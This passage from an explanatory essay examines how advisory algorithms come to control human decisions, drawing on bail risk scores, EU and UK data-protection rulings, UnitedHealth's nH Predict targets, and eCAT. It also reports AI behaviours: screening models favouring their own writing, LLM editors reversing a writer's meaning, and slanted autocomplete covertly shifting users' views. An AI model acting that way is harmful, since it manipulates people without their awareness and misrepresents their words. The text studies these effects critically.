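This range understates the uncertainty. It depends on the assumptions that judges used the risk levels equally often at both cut-offs and that judges who had ignored them would respond like the others. It also leaves out sampling error, which was considerable because the data covered less than three months before the reform. A simpler check supports the result. Judges could have learned almost nothing new from a "low risk" label for people arrested for misdemeanours who had no risk factors, yet lenient decisions for this group rose by about 15 percentage points from 66 percent.

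Albright's explanation is liability. A judge who releases someone who then commits a crime faces public anger, but can say the decision followed the legislature's recommendation. In the bridge example, if following a suggestion to leave the bridge alone cut the personal cost of a missed repair from 3 to 2, the inspector's threshold would rise from 0.25 to 0.33. The deviation cost is then the protection a person gives up by disagreeing. Going against cautious advice can also bring extra blame. Albright cites a Milwaukee district attorney who faced calls for removal after a man released on low bail committed a lethal crime. Critics said, among other things, that the bail was inconsistent with the risk assessment.

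The Kentucky data fit this explanation but don't show why any judge decided as they did. The recommendation came from the legislature, so some judges may have followed it because they thought elected lawmakers should decide how readily courts release people, rather than because they feared blame. The 14-point cut-off was certainly a policy choice. It produced a recommendation of lenient bail in 90 percent of cases, while judges had previously granted it in 32 percent. A cut-off of about 4 points would have matched what judges already did.

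Judges still often went against the recommendation. A rise of 15 points from 31 percent means that they demanded money bail in roughly half of the cases where the law recommended against it. Even so, the recommendation had a large influence, given that a judge could reject it in two words.

### Where the law draws the line

A similar problem arises in data protection law. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right, with some exceptions, not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation might try to avoid this rule by having an employee sign every decision. The rule wouldn't apply to the inspector, because a bridge grade isn't a decision about a person, but the legal tests can still be used to examine the case.

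In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the EU's highest court, the CJEU, ruled on the case of a woman who was refused a loan after the lender received a negative report from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. She asked SCHUFA about the data behind the report. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret and said that its business partners made the decisions. The German court that referred the case pointed out that, if SCHUFA was right, it wouldn't have to explain the score because it hadn't decided anything, and the lender couldn't explain it because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

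The court rejected SCHUFA's argument. According to the National Law Review, the court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it to enter into, carry out or end a contract. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* quotes the court's observation that a poor score led to a refusal "in almost all cases". The court left the German judges to decide whether national law contained a valid exception.

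By this standard, the suggested grade would be the real decision if the signed grade nearly always followed it. That fits an inspector who accepts a 3 to avoid the second form, but it might also fit one who examines every bridge thoroughly and happens to agree with a good tool. Treating both inspectors alike may be acceptable in law, because the woman needed an explanation from someone who could give one, whether the lender's staff had followed the score out of fear, haste or conviction.

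The UK's version of the regulation now contains a more direct test. Under Article 22A, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". In 2026 the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, published findings on how this test works in recruitment. According to the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, a person must have real influence before the decision takes effect, and the authority, discretion and competence to change it. Helping to design the scoring system doesn't count, because that happens long before any decision about a particular candidate.

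The evidence suggested that employers' hiring tools did more than support decisions, contrary to what most employers told the ICO. These employers said their tools played only a supporting role because a hiring manager reviewed the scores and selected the candidates. In the ICO's case study, a tool marks each candidate red, amber or green. Managers have been trained to review everyone, but a manager studies the green candidates, looks at some of the amber ones and glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The red candidates have received solely automated decisions, even though a person confirmed the rejections.

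Nothing in the case study suggests that the manager would get into trouble for overriding a candidate's red rating. The obstacle is the time it takes to read the application, as with Aghion and Tirole's overloaded principal. The ICO therefore judges human involvement separately for each candidate, and one hiring round can contain both human and automated decisions. Similarly, the bridge inspector could decide the first grade of the morning but leave the seventh to the tool by signing it after a glance.

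The inspector who felt the jolt is harder to classify under the UK test. This inspector had the authority and competence to change the grade, considered the matter seriously, believed the grade should be 4 and signed for a 3. The ICO contrasts people who can exercise real influence with people who apply an output without meaningful consideration, and the inspector doesn't clearly belong to either group. Much would depend on whether an inspector still has "discretion" when the office calls after every change.

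The European Data Protection Supervisor oversees how EU institutions handle personal data. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) warns that people may not override a system because they fear the consequences, especially if the system later proves right. One of its examples is a tool that police in Durham, England, used from 2017 to rate suspects' risk of reoffending. Officers had the final say on custody or rehabilitation but frequently followed the tool.

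The EDPS proposes a presumption of automation where people rely heavily on recommendations. Under this presumption, the organisation should treat the system as if it operated by itself and provide effective oversight to match. This is advice on implementation and isn't legally binding, but it would suit the bridge authority, which could add a safeguard without first establishing whether each inspector had signed out of fear, fatigue or agreement.

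### Whether a right to overrule is enough

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) doubts that better definitions would solve the problem. Green examined 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents. Twenty restrict solely automated decisions, 14 emphasise that officials keep their discretion, and seven require human involvement to be meaningful. All 41 are based on the assumption that people can oversee an algorithm effectively, which Green argues most research contradicts.

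Organizations can easily satisfy a ban on solely automated decisions with a token signature. Discretion to ignore an algorithm's advice gives people more power, but they tend to be poor judges of when the algorithm is wrong, and often reject good advice and accept bad advice. The seven stricter policies typically call for reviewers to understand the system and avoid depending on it. But studies have found that explanations can increase people's trust in incorrect recommendations, and that people still tend to defer to automated systems even after training and explicit instructions to check.

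Green finds a contradiction in the 2016 case *State v. Loomis*. Wisconsin's supreme court allowed judges to consult a risk score when sentencing, provided they used their own discretion, and it upheld Loomis's sentence partly because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. But a score can improve sentencing only if it changes some sentences. Likewise, the inspector's tool can help only if it influences some of the inspector's decisions.

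Some guidance treats frequent disagreement with an algorithm as a sign of genuine oversight. Green replies that if an algorithm needs overruling that often, the agency should improve it or stop using it. An inspector could also easily meet a quota of overrides in the wrong cases, by changing ten grades on bridges that hardly matter while still approving the grade of 3 on the failing bearing.

The evidence is less damaging to the right to overrule than Green's conclusion suggests. Much of it concerns how well people judge an algorithm's accuracy on average, and an average can hide a small number of valuable corrections. Green mentions an evaluation from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, in which child-welfare staff overrode many of a screening tool's errors. Overrides seem most worth protecting where the person has information the tool lacks, as the inspector did after feeling the jolt. Even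 so, Green's evidence is a good reason not to expect better grades just because refusing has become easy.

Green also objects that requiring a person to have the final say lets an agency praise its algorithm when things go well and blame the employee when they don't. After Detroit police arrested the wrong man because of a faulty facial recognition match, the police chief blamed a sloppy investigation, and the companies behind the system blamed its users. Green argues that the people who chose to introduce the system were more responsible.

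He would therefore require an agency to justify an algorithm in writing before adopting it, with evidence that the planned human oversight works, and to get approval after a public review. The bridge authority would have to show that inspectors grade bridges better with the tool than without it, and that inspectors who feel a deck jolt still enter a 4. Under the existing arrangement, if the bearing fails, investigators will find the inspector's signature under a grade of 3 and no second form.

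## How optional advice hardens into control

The bridge authority could leave the words "suggested grade" on its form for years, and never require inspectors to accept the grade, while the suggestion became harder to refuse. Managers might start judging inspectors by how closely they follow it. The scheduler might come to favour reports that inspectors wrote with the tool's help. A designer might drop some of the alternatives from the form. Once most inspectors accept the suggestions, the authority's records will make the tool look more accurate than it is, which weakens the case of anyone who disagrees.

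### A prediction that became a target

Many older Americans get Medicare, their public health insurance, through private insurers under a program called Medicare Advantage. After a hospital stay, the insurer pays for a nursing home only while the patient needs daily skilled care. NaviHealth, which UnitedHealth Group bought in 2020, manages these nursing home stays for several insurers. Its software, nH Predict, estimates how many days a patient will stay by comparing the patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical abilities with those of six million earlier patients in a database.

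The Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist* page reproduces a 2023 investigation by Casey Ross and Bob Herman of the health news site STAT, who obtained internal documents and interviewed former employees. NaviHealth's case managers, who included nurses and therapists, gathered the medical records, ran the algorithm and decided whether to press for more days or recommend that payment stop. One of the company's physicians then made the final decision, so the next stage was a person and not an automated core. The case manager was still in much the same position as the bridge inspector, because software supplied a number and a professional who knew more about the individual case could argue for a different one.

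Several former employees told Ross and Herman that the algorithm was useful, and that the problem was how managers applied it after the acquisition. One case manager's performance goals called for keeping stays within 3 percent of the days the algorithm projected in 2022, and within less than 1 percent in 2023. NaviHealth totaled the days for all of a case manager's patients, so if the algorithm projected a combined 100 days for ten patients, they could stay a combined 101.

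A total like this allows an extension for any one patient but makes each extension hard to grant. Suppose one of the ten needs five more days of intravenous antibiotics and the other nine need what the algorithm predicted. The total is then 105, and the case manager can meet the target only by cutting four days from the other nine patients' stays. A larger caseload doesn't help much. One case manager had 27 patients, including a man in his 80s whom the algorithm had allotted 17 days. If all 27 had the same allotment, their total would be 459 days, and 1 percent of that is less than one five-day extension.

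The drop from 3 percent to 1 percent may overstate how much stricter the target became. The 2023 document counted "short stays", meaning patients who soon went back to hospital or chose to recover at home, and the 2022 document didn't mention them. Short stays lower the total, which leaves more room for long ones. Perversely, this means a patient who relapses and returns to hospital after three days improves the case manager's figure.

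Former employees said that missing the target could lead to discipline or dismissal, even if Medicare's rules justified the extra days. One said the prediction had become "a tool that you'd better make it happen or there's consequences". Amber Lynch, an occupational therapist, said NaviHealth fired her for missing performance goals that included length of stay, and for filing documents late. In the terms of the deviation-cost model, employees risked a personal loss for every day beyond the prediction, whatever the medical reason.

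### What UnitedHealth denies

UnitedHealth told STAT that it does not use the tool to deny care and gives employees no incentive to do so. A spokesperson said that the 1 percent target was one of several measures, that supervisors looked into why someone missed it, and that nobody applied it to an individual patient. In Becker's *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*, a spokesperson for Optum, the UnitedHealth division that runs NaviHealth, repeated the denial, saying that qualified physicians make these decisions, "not AI".

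UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) gives a more detailed account, backed by sworn declarations. Case managers, whom the company calls care coordinators, may approve further coverage but not deny it. If they can't establish that a stay is medically necessary, they refer the case to a physician, who applies Medicare's criteria without relying on nH Predict. The company says the tool helps families and nursing homes plan for discharge. The tool also helps set the dates on which coordinators review a patient's coverage, although the coordinators decide the final schedule.

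Much of this is compatible with what the former employees described. If coordinators can approve more days by themselves, a target that discourages approvals can affect a case before any physician sees it. Physicians could then decide every referral conscientiously while the prediction still influenced which cases reached them and when.

The accounts conflict over how the physicians behaved. Employees complained in 2021 that reviewers were cutting off patients who still needed intravenous antibiotics, and a supervisor replied that one reviewer "isn't necessarily reading and looking at everything we're doing". In an earlier case involving another insurer, a NaviHealth medical director cited the algorithm's 16.6-day estimate when asserting that Frances Walter, an 85-year-old with a shattered shoulder, no longer qualified for coverage. The insurer stopped paying on the 17th day, and a federal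 judge later called its decision "at best, speculative".

The documents are good evidence that the target existed, but weaker evidence of control in practice. Showing control would require knowing how often patients left on the predicted date even though their case manager believed they should stay. A handful of former employees, at least one of whom had been fired, can't establish how often that happened.

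Medicare's regulator told STAT that insurers may use an algorithm to help predict a length of stay, but can't justify ending payment with "that prediction alone." A performance target could still comply with that rule, because the case manager still reassesses the patient, a physician still signs, and the prediction is never the only basis for the decision.

### Where the lawsuit stands

Patients' families sued UnitedHealth in Minnesota in November 2023, but no court has yet decided whether nH Predict determined anyone's coverage. Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the claims in February 2025 because federal Medicare law overrides them, but let two contract claims proceed. In its *Order* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota then required the company to produce, among other things, its evaluation and pay records for care coordinators and medical directors. Those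 records could show how much the target mattered to people's jobs.

UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), filed in September, denies the central allegations and notes that the court has not certified a class, so the case so far covers only the named plaintiffs. Magistrate Judge Elkins's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) had given the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to request certification and set a trial-ready date of about 6 December 2027. On 1 September, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota (2026) extended one deadline and told both sides to propose new dates for others, so a trial before 2028 looks unlikely.

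Two figures from the dispute are easy to misread. News reports and social media posts often give nH Predict a "90 percent error rate". *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands* (Potter, 2026) traces this to the complaint, which alleges that about 90 percent of appealed denials were overturned and that only about 0.2 percent of patients appealed. People with strong cases are presumably more likely to appeal, so the figure doesn't show how many of the other denials were wrong. The court also cites a Senate investigation that found UnitedHealth's denial rate for this kind of care more than doubled after it began using NaviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. Because UnitedHealth began using the company and its algorithm at the same time, the comparison can't separate their effects.

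### A screener that prefers its own prose

Pressure to follow a tool can also arise without a manager. Job applicants use language models to write their résumés, and employers use language models to screen them. Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, tested whether the screening models favour their own writing. They took 2,245 résumés that people had written before generative AI became common, and had several models write their own versions. When the models then acted as screeners, most of them strongly preferred their own version to the human one, even after the researchers controlled for content quality.

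The researchers then simulated hiring in 24 occupations. Applicants who used the same model as the screener were 23 to 60 percent more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified applicants with human-written résumés. The gap was largest in business fields such as sales and accounting. If 10 percent of applicants with human-written résumés made the shortlist, about 12 to 16 percent of those who used the model would.

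No employer has to want this result, and no rule requires applicants to use a model. But an applicant who refuses to use one is less likely to get an interview, so someone who needs the job cannot practically ignore the writing tool, even though it is formally optional.

The cost of refusing can grow as other people adopt the tool, even if the screener never changes. Suppose 100 equally qualified people compete for 10 interviews, and anyone with a model-written résumé is always 1.6 times as likely to get one as someone without. The chance for a person who writes their own is

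10 / (number of own résumés + 1.6 × number of model-written résumés).

The first person to use the model raises their chance from 10 percent to about 16. Once 99 people use it, each of them is back at 10 percent because they are competing with one another, and the one person still writing their own has fallen to about 6 percent. Users are then almost no better off than at the start, but any of them who stopped using the model would reduce their chances by more than a third.

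Xu and colleagues worry about a related "lock-in" effect, in which the style that a dominant model prefers gradually displaces others among applications. Two of their results suggest that this is not inevitable. Telling the screener to ignore where a résumé came from, or combining its ratings with those of smaller models, reduced its preference for its own text over human text by 17 to 63 percent. Results were also mixed when models compared their own résumés with those of other models, with DeepSeek-V3 favouring its own and GPT-4o showing no consistent preference. Refusing to use any model may therefore have hurt applicants' chances more than using a different model from the screener's.

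A later and much larger study by Pagan, Ebling and colleagues (2026), *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models*, tested the choice between models. It had 11 models write cover letters for 50 candidates in each of ten jobs, and had nine of those models score the applications. Each job had 25 strong candidates and 25 moderate ones. In the worst combination of writers and screener, the choice of writing model pushed about 1.8 of the 25 strong candidates below weaker ones.

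The effect was smaller in realistic conditions. When screeners saw only the letter, the most favoured writing model had an average advantage of 0.45 points on a 10-point scale. When they also saw the candidate's CV, the largest average advantage was 0.12. Some screeners still favoured their own letters, by up to 0.22 points, but Claude Haiku 4.5 showed essentially no such preference. Pagan and colleagues trace most of the differences to measurable features of style, such as readability and how closely the letter matches the job advertisement. The study used only letters written by models, so it can't show what happens to an applicant who refuses to use one.

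Applicants would find it hard to respond sensibly to the screeners' preferences. Letters written by GPT-4o-mini were among the most favoured when screeners read the letter alone, but slightly disfavoured when they also read the CV. Small models that people can run free on their own laptops did worst either way. Applicants rarely know which model will read their application or what else it will see, so the safest course is to use a popular paid model and accept most of what it suggests.

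Most of those suggestions concern wording, so an applicant can accept them and still decide what to say. But a change in wording can easily change the claim as well. Someone who helped with a project for two weeks may think "spearheaded" is the wrong word for it, yet leave it in because the screener seems to score such words highly. The model has then determined what the applicant claims about their own past, and the applicant knows the claim is inflated.

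Employers also lose out when every application suits the screener equally well, because the applications are then of little use for choosing between candidates. Pagan and colleagues cite an analysis of the job site Freelancer.com by Galdin and Silbert, who found that widespread use of AI made written applications much less informative and that, as a result, highly able workers were hired 19 percent less often.

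### Options that disappear from the form

A designer can also make advice harder to refuse by limiting what else people can enter. Suppose the bridge form asks inspectors who reject a suggested grade to pick a reason from a list, and an update shortens the list to "crack width", "corrosion" and "missing concrete". The inspector who felt the deck jolt can still reject the 3, but only by giving a false reason. If the inspector accepts the 3 instead, the record will show agreement, and an investigator reading it later won't know that the form had no place for the real objection.

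Talbert (2026), in *When Government Algorithms Quietly Become Rules*, argues that something similar happens in US government offices. One example is the Electronic Claims Analysis Tool, or eCAT, which examiners at the Social Security Administration must use when they first decide whether someone qualifies for disability benefits. It leads them through a five-step evaluation on a series of screens, then generates the official explanation of the decision. A regulation sets the five steps, but the software determines the order in which examiners consider the evidence, which choices they see at each stage and how they set out their reasons. If someone challenges the decision, judges work from eCAT's explanation.

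As evidence that such design choices affect outcomes, Talbert cites a software update that stopped examiners from "inadvertently" using Medical-Vocational Rule 204.00 to determine a claim. The agency did not change the regulation. But "inadvertently" suggests that the agency was preventing a mistake. If the law never allowed examiners to use the rule that way, the update took no legitimate option from them. The example shows that the agency can block a line of reasoning for every examiner at once, but not that it has blocked one the law allows.

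The second, stronger example is a risk assessment tool that Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) uses when deciding whether to detain people. At some point, ICE removed "release" from the recommendations the tool could make. According to Talbert, one study, which he doesn't name, estimated that this halved the number of releases.

Removing one possible recommendation changes what counts as disobedience. While the tool could recommend release, an officer who released someone was often following its advice. Once that option was removed, every release departed from what the tool could recommend, even if the officer's view of the person was the same as before. The officer also lost the protection of citing the tool if a release went badly. Albright suspects that this kind of protection made Kentucky's judges more lenient.

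US agencies must usually announce a new binding rule and let the public comment before they adopt it. Calling a rule "guidance" doesn't always exempt it from this process, because courts also ask whether it has a binding practical effect, meaning that it constrains officials' discretion across cases. Talbert proposes applying this test to software and treating a tool as a possible rule when officials have to use it in decisions about benefits, liberty or similar interests, when its design limits the lawful lines of reasoning open to them, and when its output becomes part of the record that courts review.

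An agency could reply that eCAT only organises individual decisions, and federal law exempts purely procedural rules from public comment. Talbert answers that an examiner can't adjust the software's limits to suit a case, because the designers fixed them in advance. His answer is persuasive where the software removes a lawful outcome or argument, but less so for the order of the screens, since some question has to come first on any form. Talbert partly accepts this and excludes minor interface changes. His article is an opinion piece and cites no court that has applied the test to a software menu, so the argument remains a proposal.

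The practical-effect test is useful for advisory tools generally because it compares what people can do before and after a change, regardless of how the tool is labeled. It also detects when the option to reject advice has been removed, which a count of overrides would miss because people can't use an option that no longer exists.

### Accuracy that comes from obedience

Once people follow a prediction closely, their compliance starts to count as evidence for it. Suppose a tool predicts that a group of patients will need an average of 17 days in a nursing home, when they need 21. If nobody acts on the prediction, the patients stay 21 days on average and the tool is visibly wrong by 4.

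Now suppose that 80 percent of them leave on the predicted day because the insurer stops paying, and the others stay for the full 21. The average stay is

0.8 × 17 + 0.2 × 21 = 17.8 days.

The tool's error appears to have fallen from 4 days to 0.8, although the tool predicts patients' needs no better than before. If *a* is the share of patients who leave on the predicted day, the apparent error is (1 − *a*) × 4 days.

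| Patients who leave on the predicted day | Average stay | Apparent error | Real error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.0 days | 4.0 days | 4 days |
| 50% | 19.0 days | 2.0 days | 4 days |
| 80% | 17.8 days | 0.8 days | 4 days |
| 95% | 17.2 days | 0.2 days | 4 days |

A target like NaviHealth's would push an organisation down this table. A stricter target makes the tool appear more accurate, which makes the target easier to justify.

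Retraining the tool on recent stays corrects the error only slowly. If it learns to predict the latest average, its next prediction is 17.8 days, which is still 3.2 days too short. When 80 percent of patients leave on the predicted day, each round of retraining removes a fifth of the remaining error, and it takes seven rounds to bring the error under one day. At 95 percent, it takes 28 rounds. If everyone leaves on the predicted day, the tool never improves. All the correction comes from patients who stay longer than predicted, and a length-of-stay target discourages those longer stays.

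The prediction can also be too long. If patients need only 13 days but their nursing home keeps them for the 17 that the insurer has agreed to pay for, the prediction still looks right, and the insurer pays for four unnecessary days. This is a realistic worry, because Ross and Herman report that nursing homes spent decades profiting from unnecessarily long stays.

The invented example assumes that someone knows the patients need 21 days. In practice, the records show how long patients stayed, which depends on much more than their health. Ziad Obermeyer, a physician who studies bias in algorithms, told STAT that length of stay "is not some biological variable". It also depends on whether a patient has family to help, a home they can get around in, and money to pay for extra days. Records of past stays may therefore reflect insurers' earlier decisions to stop paying, and a tool trained on them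 will predict those decisions along with recoveries.

It is unknown whether nH Predict's accuracy is inflated in this way. When Ross and Herman investigated, NaviHealth had published no study of how well the tool performed and couldn't point to a peer-reviewed one. A useful study would have to measure something the prediction doesn't directly determine, such as whether patients could manage at home or soon returned to hospital. It would also have to compare them with similar patients whose stays the prediction hadn't influenced. Armstrong and O'Rourke's oracle avoids the problem because it earns a reward only for answers that nobody reads, which therefore can't influence the outcome.

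A flattering track record makes advice harder to refuse because whoever disagrees has to prove it wrong. In one training document, NaviHealth told case managers that if a nurse argued a patient wasn't safe to leave, they should point out that the projection came from a comparison with similar patients across the country. The document suggested asking, "Why would this patient be any different?" The company said the aim was to get nursing homes to supply evidence. That is a fair request if the comparison shows what similar patients needed. But if it mainly shows when their insurers stopped paying, the nurse has to argue against discharge dates that resulted from people following earlier projections.

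### When following the advice is right

The main objection is that people may follow a tool because it makes better decisions than they do. If so, a target, a shorter menu or a missing option could improve decisions, and an organisation that made refusal easy would be letting employees make mistakes the tool could have prevented.

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang provide some of the best evidence for this view in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, a study of bail decisions. After accounting for the unknown outcomes of detained defendants, they found that 90 percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most of these overrides were no better than random decisions. The other 10 percent did better than the algorithm in both accuracy and fairness. The evidence on why is only suggestive, but these judges seemed more likely to use relevant information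 that the algorithm lacked and less likely to overreact to dramatic events.

This is a serious problem for anyone who defends a right to override on the grounds that overrides improve decisions. Suppose ten judges override equally often, and each override by the nine weaker judges does one unit of harm. Each override by the tenth judge would have to do more than nine units of good for the group's overrides to help overall. An agency that had to choose between allowing all overrides and allowing none might reasonably allow none.

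Most agencies, though, could instead look for the judges whose overrides turn out well, or ask everyone who overrides to name the information the algorithm lacked. A deviation cost is a poor substitute for either, because it discourages the judges who mind it most, and the study gives no reason to think that they make the worst decisions.

The finding also may not apply to a tool that predicts something other than what the decision is about. A bail algorithm estimates how likely a defendant is to misbehave if released, which is close to what the judge needs to know. nH Predict estimates how long a patient will stay, while the insurer has to determine whether that patient still needs daily skilled care. A case manager may accept the statistics and still know that a patient needs another week of intravenous antibiotics.

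Even where the tool is better, its quality doesn't show who is in control. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studied the overrides that judges made, which leaves out the cases where a judge wanted to override but gave way to avoid trouble. Those cases would reveal de facto control. A low success rate among the overrides doesn't show that judges lacked control either, because a judge who decides badly against the tool's advice has still made the decision.

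The difference matters most when a good tool goes wrong. Two hospitals could get identical results with a length-of-stay tool until a faulty update makes it predict 17 days for everyone. If case managers use the prediction as information, they will notice that a stroke patient and a man with a sprained knee have the same predicted stay, and ignore it. If they have learned to meet the predicted date whatever they think of it, they will discharge both patients on day 17.

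The lawsuit against UnitedHealth now depends on the same distinction. According to UnitedHealth Group, the judge dismissed the claims that would have required the court to assess whether the clinical decisions were reasonable. The remaining question, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, is whether the company kept its written promise that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions. In principle, UnitedHealth could have been right about when every patient should go home and still have broken that promise.

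## Being steered without noticing

NaviHealth's case managers knew what the algorithm predicted, and those who objected could identify what was pressuring them. An advisory tool can also change people's work without their noticing, in which case nobody objects to the change.

*Steering* is any change in a person's output that the tool causes, whether or not the change is an improvement. It is *unnoticed* when the person doesn't perceive it or wrongly credits the result to their own judgement. This can happen in three ways. A bridge inspector may not notice a bias in the tool's suggestions, such as a rating of 3 for nearly every damaged bearing. An inspector who does notice the bias may still not realise that their own standard for a 3 has changed since they started using the tool. Or the inspector may adopt the tool's remark about rust and later remember it as their own.

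There is some evidence that people claim too much of the credit. In *College students' metacognitive awareness of generative-AI reliance*, students who used ChatGPT freely showed more self-serving attribution than students whose use included a reflection step. Self-serving attribution means taking credit for good results and blaming bad ones on something else. On the researchers' index, the free-use group averaged 0.42 and the reflection group averaged 0.21.

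### Persuasion, lies, mistakes and spelling

Open persuasion is different because people know someone is trying to convince them and can allow for it. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, 2,144 people in the United States discussed an economic question with ChatGPT, which had instructions to argue them out of their view. ChatGPT was less persuasive with those who had first read that its training data leaned towards the other political party.

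Lying and honest error are things an adviser does, while unnoticed steering happens to the person who gets the advice. A liar says something they believe to be false, but a tool can steer people with only true statements by selecting which ones they see. An honest error, a false suggestion that nobody intended, also steers people unnoticed if they adopt it without realising.

Suppose an inspector types "corosion", the form changes it to "corrosion", and the inspector never notices. This is unnoticed steering by the definition, though nobody would object to it. The definition leaves open whether a change does harm, and this one does none, because a dictionary settles the spelling and the tool can't change the dictionary. The inspector would have approved the correction before ever using the tool. When a tool changes someone's opinion, their approval afterwards means less, because the tool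 may also have shifted the standard they judge by.

The correction must also keep the inspector's meaning, which the program sometimes has to guess. If the inspector types "the crack is noe growing", the program could change it to "now growing" or "not growing", and a tired inspector might not notice either change.

Language models often change more than the spelling when they edit. Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, had three commercial models edit 86 student essays about self-driving cars. One student had written that "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons" and that "perhaps" America wasn't ready. Claude Haiku, told to correct the grammar, wrote that the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits, which reverses the comparison, and dropped the "perhaps". In a smaller example from *Same Change, Different Meaning* (2026), an AI editor changes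 "roughly 1.5 percent water" to "exactly 1.5 percent" without any new measurement.

### Essays with a slanted autocomplete

The most direct evidence that people miss a tool's influence comes from *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2026). The researchers ran two experiments with 2,582 participants, following plans they had registered in advance. In an earlier study, *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023), 1,506 people wrote about whether social media is good for society. An assistant set up to argue one side shifted both their posts and their answers to a later survey.

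*AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) gives the fullest description of the new experiments. In the first, 1,485 people wrote a short essay on standardised testing in schools. Some wrote without AI. Others saw suggestions of about 24 words from GPT-3.5, which was set up to favour testing, and could accept them with the tab key. A third group read a list of the AI's arguments, then wrote without its help. Everyone then answered a survey that mixed questions about testing with unrelated ones to disguise its purpose.

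On a five-point scale, people who wrote with the slanted autocomplete ended up nearly half a point closer to its position than those who wrote alone. The average would shift that much if about half of them moved one step, say from "not sure" to leaning in favour. The autocomplete also had more effect than the list of arguments, so reading the arguments can't explain the whole shift.

The shift appeared even among the roughly 30 percent who accepted none of the suggested text. They chose to refuse, so they weren't a random group. But opponents of testing were presumably more likely to refuse, which should have made a shift towards the AI's position harder to find.

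The second experiment measured the opinions of 1,097 people weeks before they wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. This time GPT-4 supplied the suggestions, which leaned liberal or conservative depending on the topic. People again moved towards the AI's position, and the control group didn't.

Few people seem to have noticed the steering. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* reports that about three quarters of those who got suggestions called them "reasonable and balanced", which means they missed the tool's slant. Most also denied that the assistant had influenced their thinking or arguments. They may have missed a change in their own views, but any one of them could be right, because an average shift of half a point is possible even if half the participants' views didn't change at all. The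 averages can't show whether a given person's views changed.

In the second experiment, the researchers told some people about the bias before they wrote and others immediately afterwards, and neither message reduced the shift. "Nothing helped," said Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn't just change how you write*.

Warnings do work in some other settings. One made ChatGPT's open arguments about economics less persuasive, although it named the other party and was probably more provocative than a plain notice of bias. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, people classified tissue samples with an AI that gave wrong advice about one kind of sample, then continued without the AI. Those warned that the AI could make errors took on less of its bias. They could check the advice against the tissue sample in front of them. An essay writer who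 is warned has less to check, because each suggestion may be reasonable and the slant shows only in what is missing.

Williams-Ceci told Dolan that the experiments weren't designed to identify the psychological cause. People may adjust their opinions to fit what they wrote, infer their opinions from it, or find the slanted arguments easier to recall. The experiments measured only short-term effects, so they don't show whether the new opinions last or whether months of use would strengthen them.

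An inspector's grade is more like a quick visual judgement than an essay, but an algorithm can bias such judgements too. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, people decided whether a group of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy, then saw a biased algorithm's answer. They changed their answer in about a third of the cases where the algorithm disagreed, and working with it made their own judgements more biased.

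### From writing to evaluating

Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026), in *Reactive Writers*, studied how suggestions influence people as they write. They interviewed 19 people who had just written about social media with a slanted assistant, and played back each session so the writer could explain what they had been thinking. They also analysed 1,291 sessions from the 2023 experiment by Jakesch and colleagues, including 462 in which people wrote without AI.

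The timing of the suggestions mattered because they appeared after about two seconds without typing, when a writer stops to think of the next point. "Now I'm not thinking about what I'm writing," one participant said. "I'm reading the sentence." Instead of working out what they think, writers decide whether they agree with the suggestion, which is easier. Bhat and colleagues call this reactive writing.

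Many writers accepted any suggestion that fitted their general view, and some accepted any that didn't contradict it. One had planned to write mostly about the benefits of social media but accepted a series of critical suggestions because they "weren't wrong". If a writer would agree with ten points in favour of social media and ten against, a tool that offers only the ten against can lead them to write a wholly critical essay in which they believe every sentence. The collector in *Feedback Gerrymandering* had similar power over honest judgements.

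Writers then shortened the text, swapped "however" for "but" and added stories from their own lives, usually without changing the underlying idea. A writer can easily mistake the tool's idea for their own when the examples and wording really are theirs. But some people credited the assistant when they watched the replay. One said they wouldn't have thought of misinformation and hate speech without it.

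Suggestions still influenced people who rejected them. Two people who disliked the assistant's stance wrote rebuttals to it, so its suggestions determined their subject. This may help explain why opinions also shifted among people in the later experiments who accepted none of the suggested text.

The writers nevertheless felt in control, because they could delete or change anything. One noticed drifting from a neutral position and didn't mind, reasoning that "if I disagreed with it, I could take it back." Another denied any influence "because in the end I chose not to use some of its suggestions." But rejecting some suggestions doesn't show that the others had no effect, and the writers couldn't choose which ideas the assistant offered. Two participants said they eventually began pressing tab without reading the whole sentence.

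The session records fit this account. On average, people with the assistant took about 31 percent of their text from it but finished only 7.5 percent sooner, which suggests that they spent much of the saved time evaluating suggestions. Those with the positive assistant wrote more about global connections, and those with the critical one wrote more about addiction, bullying and loneliness. This difference between groups is better evidence of steering than a match between suggestions and topics within a session, because the assistant builds on what the writer has already typed, so a match may reflect the writer's influence on the suggestions.

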